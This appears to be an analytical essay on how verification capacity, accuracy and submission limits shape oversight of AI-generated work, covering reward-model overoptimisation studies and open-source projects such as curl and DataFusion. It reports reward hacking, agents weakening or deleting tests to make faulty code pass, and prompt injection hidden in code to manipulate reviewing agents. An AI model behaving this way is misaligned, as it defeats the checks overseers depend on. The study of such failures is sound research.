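Avestimehr and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing what to check when the budget is too small to check everything, because the best choice depends on how well the system can rank its candidates. Lei You analyses a case in which a quick screen does the ranking. A fraction p of the items are informative, meaning that a careful check would reveal something about the question. The screen looks at K items and gives some evidence about which ones are informative but none about the answer. A careful checker then examines B of them. The theorem assumes that the items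 are independent and that everyone can see the results of the careful checks. The analysis leaves out producers who try to fool the screen.

Under these assumptions, the theorem limits how much anyone can learn. Expressed as a limit on the share of careful checks that reach an informative item, it is:

share of useful checks ≤ p + 0.59 × √(J × K/B)

J measures the screen's quality in bits of information and is zero for a useless screen. Suppose 10% of items are informative, the checker has time for 100 items, and J is 0.01 bits, about 2% of what a perfect screen would provide. Choosing items at random would reach 10 informative ones. Screening 1,000 items first could raise this to at most 29.

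That ceiling may be unreachable. You also proves that a simple policy, checking the items with the highest scores, achieves a gain with the same square-root growth. The proof further assumes that the screen is very weak, that each item concerns a separate claim, and that the checker examines a fixed fraction of a very large pool. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula gives about 16 informative items in the example. Screening 4,000 items instead of 1,000 raises the ceiling from 29 to 47, but the estimate only from 16 to 18, because on a bell curve the best scores in a large pool are not much higher than those in a small one. Extra screening helps more when a few items score far above the rest. A team can test for this by doubling the pool and seeing whether its best few items improve.

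These results partly support the capacity view. Quick screening makes scarce experts more useful, but if the screen is weak, the number of careful checks soon becomes the limit again. The results don't show that screens must remain weak.

### The case for machine checkers

Monperrus argues for AI reviewers on the grounds that review works only if the evaluator and the producer have similar bandwidth, meaning that they get through work at a similar rate. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he applies it to research papers as well as code. A careful reader needs a few hours to evaluate one paper, and an AI system can draft fifty. At three hours each, those fifty would occupy one reader for almost four working weeks. Plagiarism detectors and compulsory author statements may remove some papers, but they don't speed up the reading of the rest. In his view,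 only automated verification can keep up with the papers AI systems produce.

Monperrus's rule is stricter than it needs to be. One teacher can mark the essays of thirty students, because marking an essay takes less time than writing it. Checkers fall behind only when more work arrives than they can check, whether or not they work at the producer's pace. But an AI system that produces fifty papers in the time it takes to read one will exceed almost any human capacity, so Monperrus's conclusion can still hold.

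Monperrus makes the full argument for software in *The End of Code Review*. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and an author often waits more than a day for useful comments. Reviewers are supposed to find defects, enforce standards, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of changes, and he claims that coding agents can now do all of this at lower cost. He argues that if people must still approve everything agents write, the queue grows with every gain in output and approval becomes a formality, so the team loses the speed of AI without getting a real check.

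He proposes that an independent agent review each change. A person would read a summary and step in only if the agents reported uncertainty or the change crossed a set level of risk. People would no longer have to inspect routine changes, but they would still decide on high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

Even under this plan, the human workload grows with output. If agents refer 5% of 1,000 weekly changes to people, the team has 50 to examine. At 10,000 changes it has 500, and the referral rate would have to fall to 0.5% to keep the number at 50. Monperrus suggests requiring several agents to agree so that fewer defects are missed, but this would probably give people more disputed changes to settle.

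His evidence that agents are ready is mostly indirect. He notes that they resolve more than 80% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real software issues, but that measures how well they write fixes, not how well they find faults in other agents' code. He also cites studies in which automated reviewers' comments were similar in quality to those of trained people. Yet he lists the direct comparison of agents and people at finding defects as an open research question, and concedes that without it, claims about which is better rely on "proxy evidence". He also acknowledges that an attacker can manipulate a reviewing agent by hiding instructions in the code. Human reviewers don't face this risk, and nobody has a complete defence against it.

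Catalini and colleagues accept that checking is slower than generation, but call AI-led verification an illusion. In their model, the price of a machine check falls as computing power grows, so the measurability gap appears to close. But a checker built like the producer may have the same blind spots and approve its mistakes. They represent this with a "correlation penalty", which makes AI systems drift away from human intentions much faster when other AI systems do the checking. They assume that the penalty is large and don't estimate it. Monperrus also considers shared blind spots a danger, but expects that using different models will limit them. If he is right, computing power can supply most of the missing checking capacity, whereas Catalini and colleagues' model implies that the extra checks would add little safety.

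### Whether human checking must stay expensive

MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) lists among the research findings that the time a person needs to check AI work is "fixed by biology". Catalini and colleagues don't measure this time in their paper. They assume a formula for the cost of verification, and they don't estimate wages, feedback times or experience for any occupation. They also take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given.

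The formula also allows the cost to verify to fall. Catalini and colleagues recommend better monitoring tools, which can shorten the feedback time, and realistic simulations, which can give junior staff the practice they no longer get at work. If such measures halved the cost to verify in the third row of the earlier table, people could afford to check 80% of tasks instead of 40%, and the gap would shrink from 60 percentage points to 20. Once machines can do 100% of tasks, any improvement in checking narrows the gap, and the gap widens only if people become worse at checking or checking becomes more expensive.

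The effect of experience on cost is uncertain too. In the core model the wage is constant, so an expert with twice the experience checks at half the cost. In an extension, pay rises faster than experience. If doubling an expert's experience multiplies the wage by 2.8, the expert works twice as fast but each check costs 40% more. Losing experience is therefore a danger in the core model, while in the extension less experienced checkers would be cheaper per check. The two versions are compatible if a general shortage of experts drives up the pay of those who remain, but the model doesn't determine how wages respond.

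AI can also take over part of the checking. Catalini and colleagues agree that people can safely use AI to find mathematical proofs, because confirming a proof is much easier than discovering it. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a standard software test, they count it as execution rather than human verification. Human verification is then whatever machines cannot yet check. Under this definition, human verification could remain the bottleneck even while the amount of it shrinks every year. Their argument is strongest for work such as corporate strategy, where nobody can state in advance exactly what would count as success and the results take years to appear.

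### What a backlog shows

A long queue shows that people have submitted more than the checkers can handle, but some of those items may not need a check. Suppose a team receives 1,000 code changes a week and can review 50. If 40 of them affect payments or passwords and the rest correct spelling, the team can review all the dangerous ones and still have a backlog of 950. Another reviewer would shorten the queue but prevent almost no harm, so checking capacity is not what limits safety in this case.

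Catalini and colleagues consider sampling and triage inevitable as AI output grows. In their model, experts go first to areas such as health care and finance, where failure is expensive for the firm. Monperrus cites a 2015 study by Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that code reviews at Microsoft rarely caught deep errors of logic and were more useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. If that holds elsewhere, a team that skips some reviews may lose less safety than one would expect from its backlog. Monperrus also cites McIntosh and colleagues, who found that software with more thorough review coverage had fewer defects after release, though this may be because careful teams both do more reviews and write better code.

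A team can investigate its backlog by checking a random sample of the items it would otherwise skip. If it examines 300 and finds no serious fault, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such items have one. That may be enough for minor website changes, but it is much less reassuring if one item in 10,000 could cause a disaster, because a sample of 300 would include no such item 97% of the time.

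## The view that accuracy is the limit

Checking more items helps only if the checker can tell good ones from bad. Those who see accuracy as the limit argue that a fast but unreliable check can be worse than a slow one, because people act on its approvals. While an item is waiting for a slow check, people at least know that nobody has approved it.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 results a week, 100 of them wrong, and a company uses only the results that pass a check. The company can choose between two checks, neither of which rejects correct results.

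| | Slow check | Fast check |
|---|---|---|
| Results checked per week | 100 | 1,000 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 50% |
| Good results approved | 90 | 900 |
| Bad results approved, on average | 0.5 | 50 |

The fast check approves ten times as many good results as the slow check, but also a hundred times as many bad ones. The slow check is better if a bad result does more than about 16 times as much harm as a good one does good. Below that, the fast check is better despite its errors. If a bad result does 20 times as much harm, the fast check leaves the company worse off than using no results at all, while the slow check still leaves it better off.

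### Three demands on a verifier

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) set three requirements for a verifier. It must be sound, meaning that its verdicts follow the truth. Checking a candidate must take far fewer resources than generating one. The verifier must also be robust under optimisation, so that a system trained to win its approval cannot regularly get false claims accepted.

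Reddy and Karmakar argue that only formal areas have verifiers that meet all three demands. Examples are proof checkers, the rules of a game and the execution of a program. Elsewhere, developers rely on human ratings, models trained to predict those ratings, or language models acting as judges. According to Reddy and Karmakar, all of these fail the third demand under enough pressure.

An ordinary accuracy test doesn't measure robustness. A verifier may judge 95% of typical answers correctly and still fail on the unusual answers that a system finds by searching for high scores, even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Reddy and Karmakar had a language model write programs and a model judge score them without running them. Among 32 ordinary attempts at a problem, the most overrated program's score was on average 0.53 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also told a model to write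 subtly wrong code, but most of that code was correct.

### Choosing the best of N candidates

A common way to search for high scores is best-of-N selection. A system generates N candidates, a verifier scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reddy and Karmakar calculate how much this improves the result when the verifier is imperfect. They assume that true quality and the verifier's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. Measured in standard deviations from the average:

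true quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

The noise has nothing to do with the score, so choosing the highest score does nothing to raise it, and on average it adds zero. Therefore:

expected gain = ρ × expected gain with a perfect verifier

With 4,096 candidates, a perfect verifier picks one that is about 3.6 standard deviations better than average. A verifier whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality picks one that is only about 1.8 standard deviations better. In a simulation with 20,000 trials for each setting, this verifier achieved 50.2% of the perfect verifier's gain.

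Generating more candidates is an inefficient way to make up for the difference. Under the same assumptions, a verifier with a correlation of 0.5 needs almost 3,000 candidates to match what a perfect one achieves with 16.

The exact proportion does not hold outside the bell-curve model. In a larger test with short computer programs, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of a perfect verifier's result with 4,096 candidates, because its errors followed patterns. A language-model judge with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 74% with 32 candidates, because it was good at recognising the best programs, though its scores for the others were inaccurate. These percentages include the quality a random choice would have had, so they aren't strictly comparable with the gains in the formula. In every test, however, more accurate verifiers made better use of extra candidates.

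### When more searching makes results worse

In the bell-curve model, extra candidates always help, though only slowly if the verifier is weak. Earlier experiments had shown that extra candidates can also make the selected answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected answers using a small model's scores and scored those answers with the large model. As they selected from more candidates, the large model's scores first rose and then fell.

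For best-of-N selection, they fitted this curve:

true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the system's usual ones, and a and b depend on the reward model. The "true" score, which is itself only another model's rating, peaks when d is a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to better true scores.

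Later work found the same problem in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train a system directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Reddy and Karmakar trained a small language model to write programs, using four sources of reward, three of which relied on a deliberately crude reward model to score the programs.

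| Source of reward | Final score from that source | Final true score | Highest true score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Reward model, updated with an AI judge's verdicts | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Reward model, updated with real test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Real tests for every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The true score comes from running the programs' tests. When the reward model was never updated, the system ended up writing very short, mostly useless programs that the reward model still scored highly. Testing 10% of recent programs and updating the reward model with the results prevented most of this damage. Updates from the AI judge helped less, because its verdicts were often wrong. Each row describes a single training run, but the results suggest that a small number of accurate checks can keep a fast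 check useful.

More searching doesn't always make results worse. In Reddy and Karmakar's larger test with short programs, results from a weak verifier levelled off, while those from a stronger one were still improving at 4,096 candidates. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) attributes the difference to which answers get the very highest scores. More candidates help if those answers are mostly correct but eventually hurt if they are mostly incorrect, even when the verifier is right about most answers overall.

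Training can also tolerate many errors if they are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write code and reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the average true score stayed within one percentage point of the score with correct results, though the uncertainty allows for a loss of almost three points. Each reversed group pushes training in the opposite direction, so when 20% are reversed, the average push still has the right direction and 60% of its full strength.

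When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with an AI judge, the best true score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and to 0.704 with one of 4 billion. A judge's mistakes tend to follow patterns that training can exploit, but these single runs can't establish that this caused the lower scores. A verifier's overall error rate is therefore not enough to predict how much damage its errors will do.

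### How false alarms cause delay

Poor accuracy can also make a check slower. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 items are bad, and that an automatic check flags 95% of bad items and 5% of good ones. On average it flags 9.5 of the 10 bad items and 49.5 of the 990 good ones. If a person needs half an hour to investigate each of these 59 alarms, the work takes 29.5 hours, about five-sixths of it spent on good items.

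| Change to the check | Alarms | Hours of investigation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 29.5 |
| Twice as fast | 59 | 29.5 |
| Perfect detection | 59.5 | 29.75 |
| False alarm rate of 1% | 19.4 | 9.7 |

Now suppose that 1,500 items arrive each week and one investigator has 40 hours for them. At a false alarm rate of 5%, investigating the alarms takes 44 hours a week, so a backlog builds up. At a rate of 1%, the same investigator could keep up with more than 4,000 items a week. A manager who saw only the backlog might hire more investigators, but would need three times the staff to handle as many items as one investigator could at the lower rate.

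Missed errors can also lengthen a queue, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. Poor work that a check catches can do the same, for instance when reviewers send back more AI-written code and then have to review it again.

### One-sided verification

A check should avoid different errors depending on what happens to the items that pass. Suppose an AI system uses every answer that its verifier accepts. One answer in ten is correct, and the verifier accepts all the correct answers and 5% of the incorrect ones. About 31% of the accepted answers are then wrong, however many the system generates. If the verifier instead accepted no incorrect answers but rejected half of the correct ones, every accepted answer would be correct, and the system would just need twice as many attempts to get the same number of correct answers. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes this argument for best-of-N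 selection.

Training shows a similar pattern. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that wrongly accepting bad answers usually does more damage than wrongly rejecting good ones. However, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found limited harm from programs that wrongly passed their tests, although it covered only small models, short tasks and brief training.

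The priorities change if a human expert will examine everything that passes. A bad item that gets through now costs the expert some time, while a good item that the check rejects may be lost for good. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, design a check for this situation, in which AI systems write many mathematical proofs and few are valid. They first cap the false alarm rate, for example at 5%, and then make the detection rate as high as possible. If a share p of the proofs is valid, the detection rate is D and the false alarm rate is F, then:

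proofs an expert reads per valid one found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − D) ÷ (p(1 − F))

Their system, OSVerify, has two parts. An error proposer looks for possible mistakes in the whole proof, then splits the proof into smaller pieces and examines each one. An error validator considers each suspected mistake separately and judges 16 times whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if a large enough share of the judgments on any one mistake call it serious. The design relies on the idea that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one.

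The table shows detection rates on research-level problems with the false alarm rate capped at 5%. The last column applies the formula to a case in which 5% of proofs are valid and the false alarm rate is at the cap.

| Check | Detection rate | Proofs read per valid one found |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| Vote among 16 judgments of the whole proof | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 9.4 |
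| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 62.3% | 8.5 |

Across all tests, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer invalid proofs on average than voting did, and the trained validator raised this reduction to 57%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose each method's rejection cutoff using the same proofs they used to measure its performance. The research-level test also contained only 35 valid proofs, so a 5% cap on false alarms allowed only one.

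Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives an example of how more accurate checking can help. OSVerify found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, that twelve rounds of review by other AI tools had missed. Liu helped to develop OSVerify and write the proof, so this isn't an independent evaluation. OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that its developers gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions still held. Liu estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours to check a paper or proof, which is slow for software but may still save experts time overall.

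### When later work depends on a false result

An error does more damage when other work depends on it. Liu describes Danus, a system in which several AI agents work on one mathematical problem. When a lemma, or intermediate result, passes a verifier, Danus adds it to a shared collection, and other agents can use it in their proofs. Liu warns that with a weak verifier, false lemmas pile up "like a denial-of-service attack", which floods a computer with useless requests. The agents then spend their time on proofs that cannot be right.

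Even a low error rate can make long proofs unreliable. If 1% of accepted lemmas are false and the errors are independent, a proof that uses 10 lemmas has about a 90% chance of containing no false lemmas, but a proof that uses 69 has only about a 50% chance. Agents can also be drawn to false lemmas, because a false statement may make a difficult theorem look easy to prove.

This resembles the verification debt that builds up when researchers rely on unchecked claims, but it is harder to notice because the lemma has passed verification. Not every false lemma matters, though. In a run of Pharos, the successor to Danus, agents collected 273 verified facts and later withdrew and re-proved one of them, but the final proof used only four of the 273.

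### Rules that require human review

Some organisations prefer a slower human check to a fast automatic one. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) write in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* that guidelines from the software security organisation OWASP and from Debian, a volunteer project that produces an operating system, require human review of all pull requests. The guidelines themselves are somewhat less strict.

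OWASP's non-binding *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* advises teams to give every AI-generated change a human owner and to merge it only after a developer has reviewed, understood and approved it. Approval by an AI reviewer is not a substitute. People should also review any changes AI makes to tests, because an agent can make faulty code pass by deleting or weakening the tests that the code fails.

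Debian's developers voted in August 2026 on eight proposals, some of which would have banned or discouraged AI-generated contributions. The winning text in *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI output before adding it to Debian. The person who used the AI can do all of this alone, so the resolution does not require an independent reviewer for every pull request.

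Both texts make a person responsible for the code, but neither provides evidence that people catch more errors than automated reviewers do.

### Accurate verdicts that come too late

The main objection to the accuracy view is that an accurate verdict cannot prevent harm that has already happened. This objection is weak when a system waits for a verdict before using an answer or a lemma, because a slow check then only delays the work. It is much stronger for social media posts, which can mislead people immediately.

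In the earlier half-life example, a perfect check that takes 16 hours prevents only 0.4% of the harm from false posts with a half-life of two hours. A crude check that catches 60% of them within an hour prevents 42%. If spammers learned to evade the crude check until it caught only 1% of their posts, it would still prevent 0.7% of the harm, more than the perfect check. But if 100 of 1,000 posts were false and the crude check had a false alarm rate of 5%, it would remove 45 true posts for every false one.

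## The view that production should be slowed or made easier to check

Some people argue that if someone with an AI tool can, in a minute, produce something that takes someone else an hour to check, the producer should have to send less or do more of the work that makes checking possible. Having more or better checkers still leaves producers free to send as much as before, in whatever form is easiest to produce.

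### Recording an argument once

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that scientific papers should be made easier to check because AI has weakened a deterrent to writing unreliable ones. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and a lot of time, which put off many people who had nothing reliable to report.

An author starts with a web of claims, evidence and assumptions and turns it into linear prose. To check whether the evidence supports the claims, a reviewer has to rebuild that web by finding each claim, looking for its evidence and guessing at assumptions the author left out. If the author recorded the web once, reviewers and careful readers would not each have to rebuild it.

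Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a graph whose nodes hold claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and whose links show, for example, that one node supports or contradicts another. A reviewer can examine one claim and its evidence without working through the whole argument, and several reviewers can divide up the graph. Software can flag simple faults, such as a claim that is marked as supported but has no linked support. The idea comes from leanblueprint, a tool that helps people break a long proof into small pieces for Lean to check. In most other fields, no program can determine whether a piece is right, so people still have to judge each one.

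Whether a blueprint saves time overall depends on how many people check the paper:

total time saved = readers × time saved per reader − author's extra time

If a blueprint takes the author ten hours and saves each reader one, it needs ten readers to make up for the time spent writing it. A paper with three reviewers and hardly any other careful readers would have too few. Ma expects AI agents to do much of the structuring, which would lower the threshold. But a blueprint that is very easy to make no longer shows that its author took any trouble, and Ma concedes that people could generate plausible false blueprints just as they do plausible false prose. The remaining advantage is that a reader can find some inconsistencies faster.

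Ma calls the saving in reviewers' time a hypothesis and proposes studies to measure it. Earlier attempts at structured publishing stalled because authors did the extra work and got little in return. Journals could make blueprints compulsory, but this might add to authors' work without reducing reviewers' work. Blueprints also don't help reviewers decide whether a result is new or important, which takes more work as the number of papers grows.

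Ma objects that hiring more reviewers doesn't make any paper less work to check. Ma also thinks better AI isn't enough, because people who profit from volume can keep using less reliable systems.

### The sender's saving and the recipients' cost

*AI Debt* (2026) extends the argument to offices, courts and schools. It defines AI debt as the accumulated obligation to repair AI-generated work that people produced faster than they validated it. Compared with Celik and Al-Hashimi's account of verification debt, the article puts more emphasis on the fact that the repair often falls to someone other than the person who created the debt. For example, a lawyer saves time by filing an unchecked brief, and the judge then has to find the invented citations.

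Suppose an employee saves two hours by having AI write a report, but ten colleagues each spend 15 minutes working out which parts they can trust. The company loses half an hour overall. If the employee spent 30 minutes checking the report before sharing it, and the colleagues could rely on that check, the company would instead save an hour and a half. The article therefore recommends that organisations measure time savings across the whole workflow. Its proposed remedies include review gates, automated citation tests and rights for recipients.

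Rights for recipients, such as the right to return an unchecked report unread, could matter more than the other measures. Senders who bear none of the burden of checking have little reason to adopt a gate voluntarily, and the risk of having a report returned gives them one. Recipients will sometimes return good reports, though.

### Apache DataFusion's open pull requests

Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the project, used to feel that every contributor deserved a careful review because opening a pull request took effort and showed commitment, but then one account opened 12 in under three hours.

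In *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, Saucer (2026), another contributor to the project, recalls receiving three AI-written pull requests for one problem in a single day and having to work out whether any person had checked them. Saucer adds that reviewers' time has been the bottleneck for as long as he has been involved, so AI worsened an existing shortage.

The maintainers responded with several changes.

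| Change | Effect that Lamb reports |
|---|---|
| People without permission to merge code may have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts | no separate figure |
| Maintainers decline work from agents that lack meaningful human oversight | no separate figure |
| Maintainers close pull requests sooner when authors ignore comments or paste in AI replies | no separate figure |
| Most automated tests run on contributors' own GitHub allowance instead of shared machines | delays fall from more than seven hours on some days to minutes |
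| Lamb asks for changes more often, even after someone else has approved the code | one proposal shrinks from over 1,200 changed lines to 191, another from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 |

On December 1, the number of open pull requests was still climbing. A limit of three per person had existed since at least October 19, but it doesn't cap the total, which can keep rising as more people contribute. The number might have grown faster without the new rules, but Lamb has no comparison that would show this.

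Moving the tests had the clearest effect. It shifted some of the burden to contributors without weakening the check, because the project still runs the full tests itself before a merge, as Apache DataFusion's *Contributor guide* explains. However, it reduced the wait for machines, and the project has a greater shortage of reviewers. To help fill that gap, the guide encourages contributors who are waiting for a review to review somebody else's work.

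The shorter proposals are closer to what Ma has in mind, because everyone who later reads the code has less to read. Lamb chose these examples himself. He needed several rounds of comments to get the shorter versions, and an author who wrote the 191-line version at the start would have spared him those rounds.

### Throttling the inflow

The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* that a project receiving more work than it can handle cannot solve the problem by allowing a longer queue. He recommends two techniques from computing, backpressure, which makes producers slow down when the system is full, and load shedding, which drops some of the items. He points to OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 2,500 open pull requests, and warns that many pull requests in such a backlog become too outdated to merge.

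If twelve items a day reach the reviewer in the earlier example, who can handle ten, turning away a third of them at random would leave eight and bring the average delay back to half a day. It would also discard a third of the good items, so this kind of load shedding works much better if the project can tell with little effort which items to drop.

Ronacher is unsure how long throttling can last. If writing code keeps getting faster, he expects pressure to let machines review it and people rubber-stamp the result. He says he doesn't know what would make that work.

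The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, tried several limits in one year. They stopped paying for vulnerability reports on February 1, 2026, after receiving a large number of invented ones, according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. Since the spring, invented reports have practically disappeared, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), but curl now receives many accurate ones. Ending the payments may have discouraged the worst reporters, but AI tools also improved in those months, so it is hard to know how much difference it made.

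The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls this "possibly our best project decision in a long while". They had feared a surge of reports in August, but only seven arrived in the first week after they reopened, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's newsletter of August 8. Apparently many people who would have sent reports in July didn't just hold them until the project reopened. The relief was temporary, and by October 9 curl had a record 24 vulnerabilities pending in one release cycle, according to that day's newsletter.

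Other organisations have placed partial limits on submissions. In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv began requiring survey articles in computer science to pass peer review before it would accept them. Ma attributes the rule to AI, which had made papers without new results quick to write. The rule saves arXiv's moderators some work, but it leaves the checking to journals and conferences, and good surveys reach readers later. Garland (2026) reports in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that Google froze its bug bounty for open-source software in October 2026. Garland describes a flood of poorly researched reports, the same problem curl had before the spring.

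### Five ways to restrict or slow submissions

Rate limits are the simplest tool. GitHub now lets maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, and *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that work by AI agents counts towards the user's limit. This kind of cap automatically slows submissions when review slows. By Little's law, a person with three open slots can submit about seven pull requests a week if each takes three days to clear, but only one and a half if each takes two weeks. A daily cap, like the one Meta puts on automated changes, doesn't adjust in this way. GitHub's evidence that the limits help is praise from maintainers, with no before-and-after figures.

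A project can also filter submissions by who sends them instead of limiting their number. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes a setting that allows only chosen collaborators to open pull requests. Pi, a coding project that Ronacher cites, automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't yet trust. The game engine Godot is less strict. Under its *Contribution policy 2026* (2026), anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests counts as new and should begin with bug fixes and documentation. A trust list is quick to apply because nobody has to read the submission, but this also means it cannot catch a bad submission from a trusted account. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that attackers used trusted developers' accounts to publish the malicious releases in two well-known cases, the xz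 backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm.

A refundable deposit makes a bad submission cost money. Suppose a project pays $500 for a valid vulnerability report, and an AI tool produces reports for $1 each, of which 1% are valid. Each report then earns $4 on average, so it pays to send thousands. If the project takes a $5 deposit and keeps it when a report is wrong, each report loses 95 cents on average. A careful researcher who is right half the time would lose an average of only $2.50 per report in deposits. But if 15% of the AI reports were valid, the deposit would have to exceed $87 to deter them, and that would shut out many honest people, especially in poorer countries. Deposits are even less useful against a large number of accurate reports, because the project has to read them all and then return the money. A project that keeps the lost deposits also makes money by rejecting reports.

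Requiring evidence with a submission makes the producer do part of the checking. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review. The respondents didn't reject AI-written pull requests outright, but they were more willing to review one if it had a limited scope, included project-specific reasons and evidence of validation beyond the automated tests, and came from someone who would answer questions and maintain the code. Rahman and colleagues call the lack of these things "reviewability debt", and even a correct change can have a lot of it. The survey recorded stated preferences, which may differ from what busy reviewers do.

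Evidence helps most when a machine can test it. According to Stenberg, people reporting flaws in curl once found it hard to write a proof of concept, a short program that triggers the flaw, but now they need only a prompt or two. A proof of concept therefore no longer shows effort, but maintainers can still run it to see whether the flaw is real. Long explanations have also become easy to produce, and someone has to read them. In his talk, Stenberg estimates that assessing a curl report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer.

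A social media platform can hold a post that spreads unusually fast until someone has checked it. In the earlier example with a half-life of two hours, the 16-hour check prevents only 0.3% of the harm. If the platform stops each false post from spreading after the first hour, 71% of the harm is still to come, and the same check, with its 80% detection rate, prevents 57%. The platform needs to check only the posts it holds, so even the small desk that handles 50 posts a day might keep up. But if 40 of those 50 are true, the platform stops them from spreading for 15 hours, and one of them could be an evacuation warning. Spammers could also divide a false claim among many accounts so that no single post spreads fast enough to be held.

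### What newcomers lose

In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb says he used to review newcomers' work first, but this had begun to hurt long-time contributors, who often waited weeks for him. He now prioritizes people who use the software, people who have contributed before, pull requests that others have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old. He admits that this creates a "chicken-and-egg problem" for anyone trying to build a record, but trusts that motivated people will find a way.

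The evidence so far suggests newcomers are having a harder time. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, analysed 294 projects and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower in 2025 than it would otherwise have been. Reviewers may have become stricter, or the pull requests may have become worse, and rejected contributors often cannot learn which. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers closed or labelled most pull requests they identified as AI slop without giving a reason. The reasons they did give ranged from a failed build to a feeling that the code looked like AI.

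Projects that turn away newcomers to save reviewers' time may lose little code in the short term. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors but supplied under 2% of the commits (recorded changes). The greater loss may come later, because some newcomers eventually become reviewers, and a project that turned them away could have a worse shortage of reviewers in five years. Catalini and colleagues have a similar fear about firms that stop training junior staff.

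Some projects restrict newcomers' tools instead of their access. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, developers of scientific software discuss barring first-time contributors from submitting AI-written code and quote a similar recommendation from the mypy project. Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey cared more about how newcomers took part in the current review than about their profiles. Judging newcomers by their participation is fairer than judging them by the age of their accounts, but a reviewer has to begin the conversation before learning anything from it. The maintainers of tldraw and Flue avoid this problem by refusing outsiders' pull requests and having their own agents write the changes, according to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026).

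### Urgent work and people outside the rules

A limit that ignores content delays urgent repairs along with everything else. Stenberg wrote in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that during curl's July break, the maintainers would not read about any emergency until August unless the person reporting it had a paid support contract. Having no limit can also delay important work, as Lamb's long-time contributors found. A separate channel for urgent items would help with both problems, provided that people don't label everything urgent. Researchers who report flaws to curl seem to exaggerate their severity. They almost never understate it, and over 90% of submissions in recent years quickly turned out to be below the two highest severity levels.

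Rules also bind only people who need something from whoever sets them. A contributor must obey DataFusion's limit to get code into DataFusion, but can open pull requests in hundreds of other projects on the same day. GitHub is still looking for a way to prevent this. Rules that require people to disclose AI use depend on their honesty. In Vanderose's sample of pull requests that maintainers had flagged as AI slop, contributors disclosed AI use in 14% of cases.

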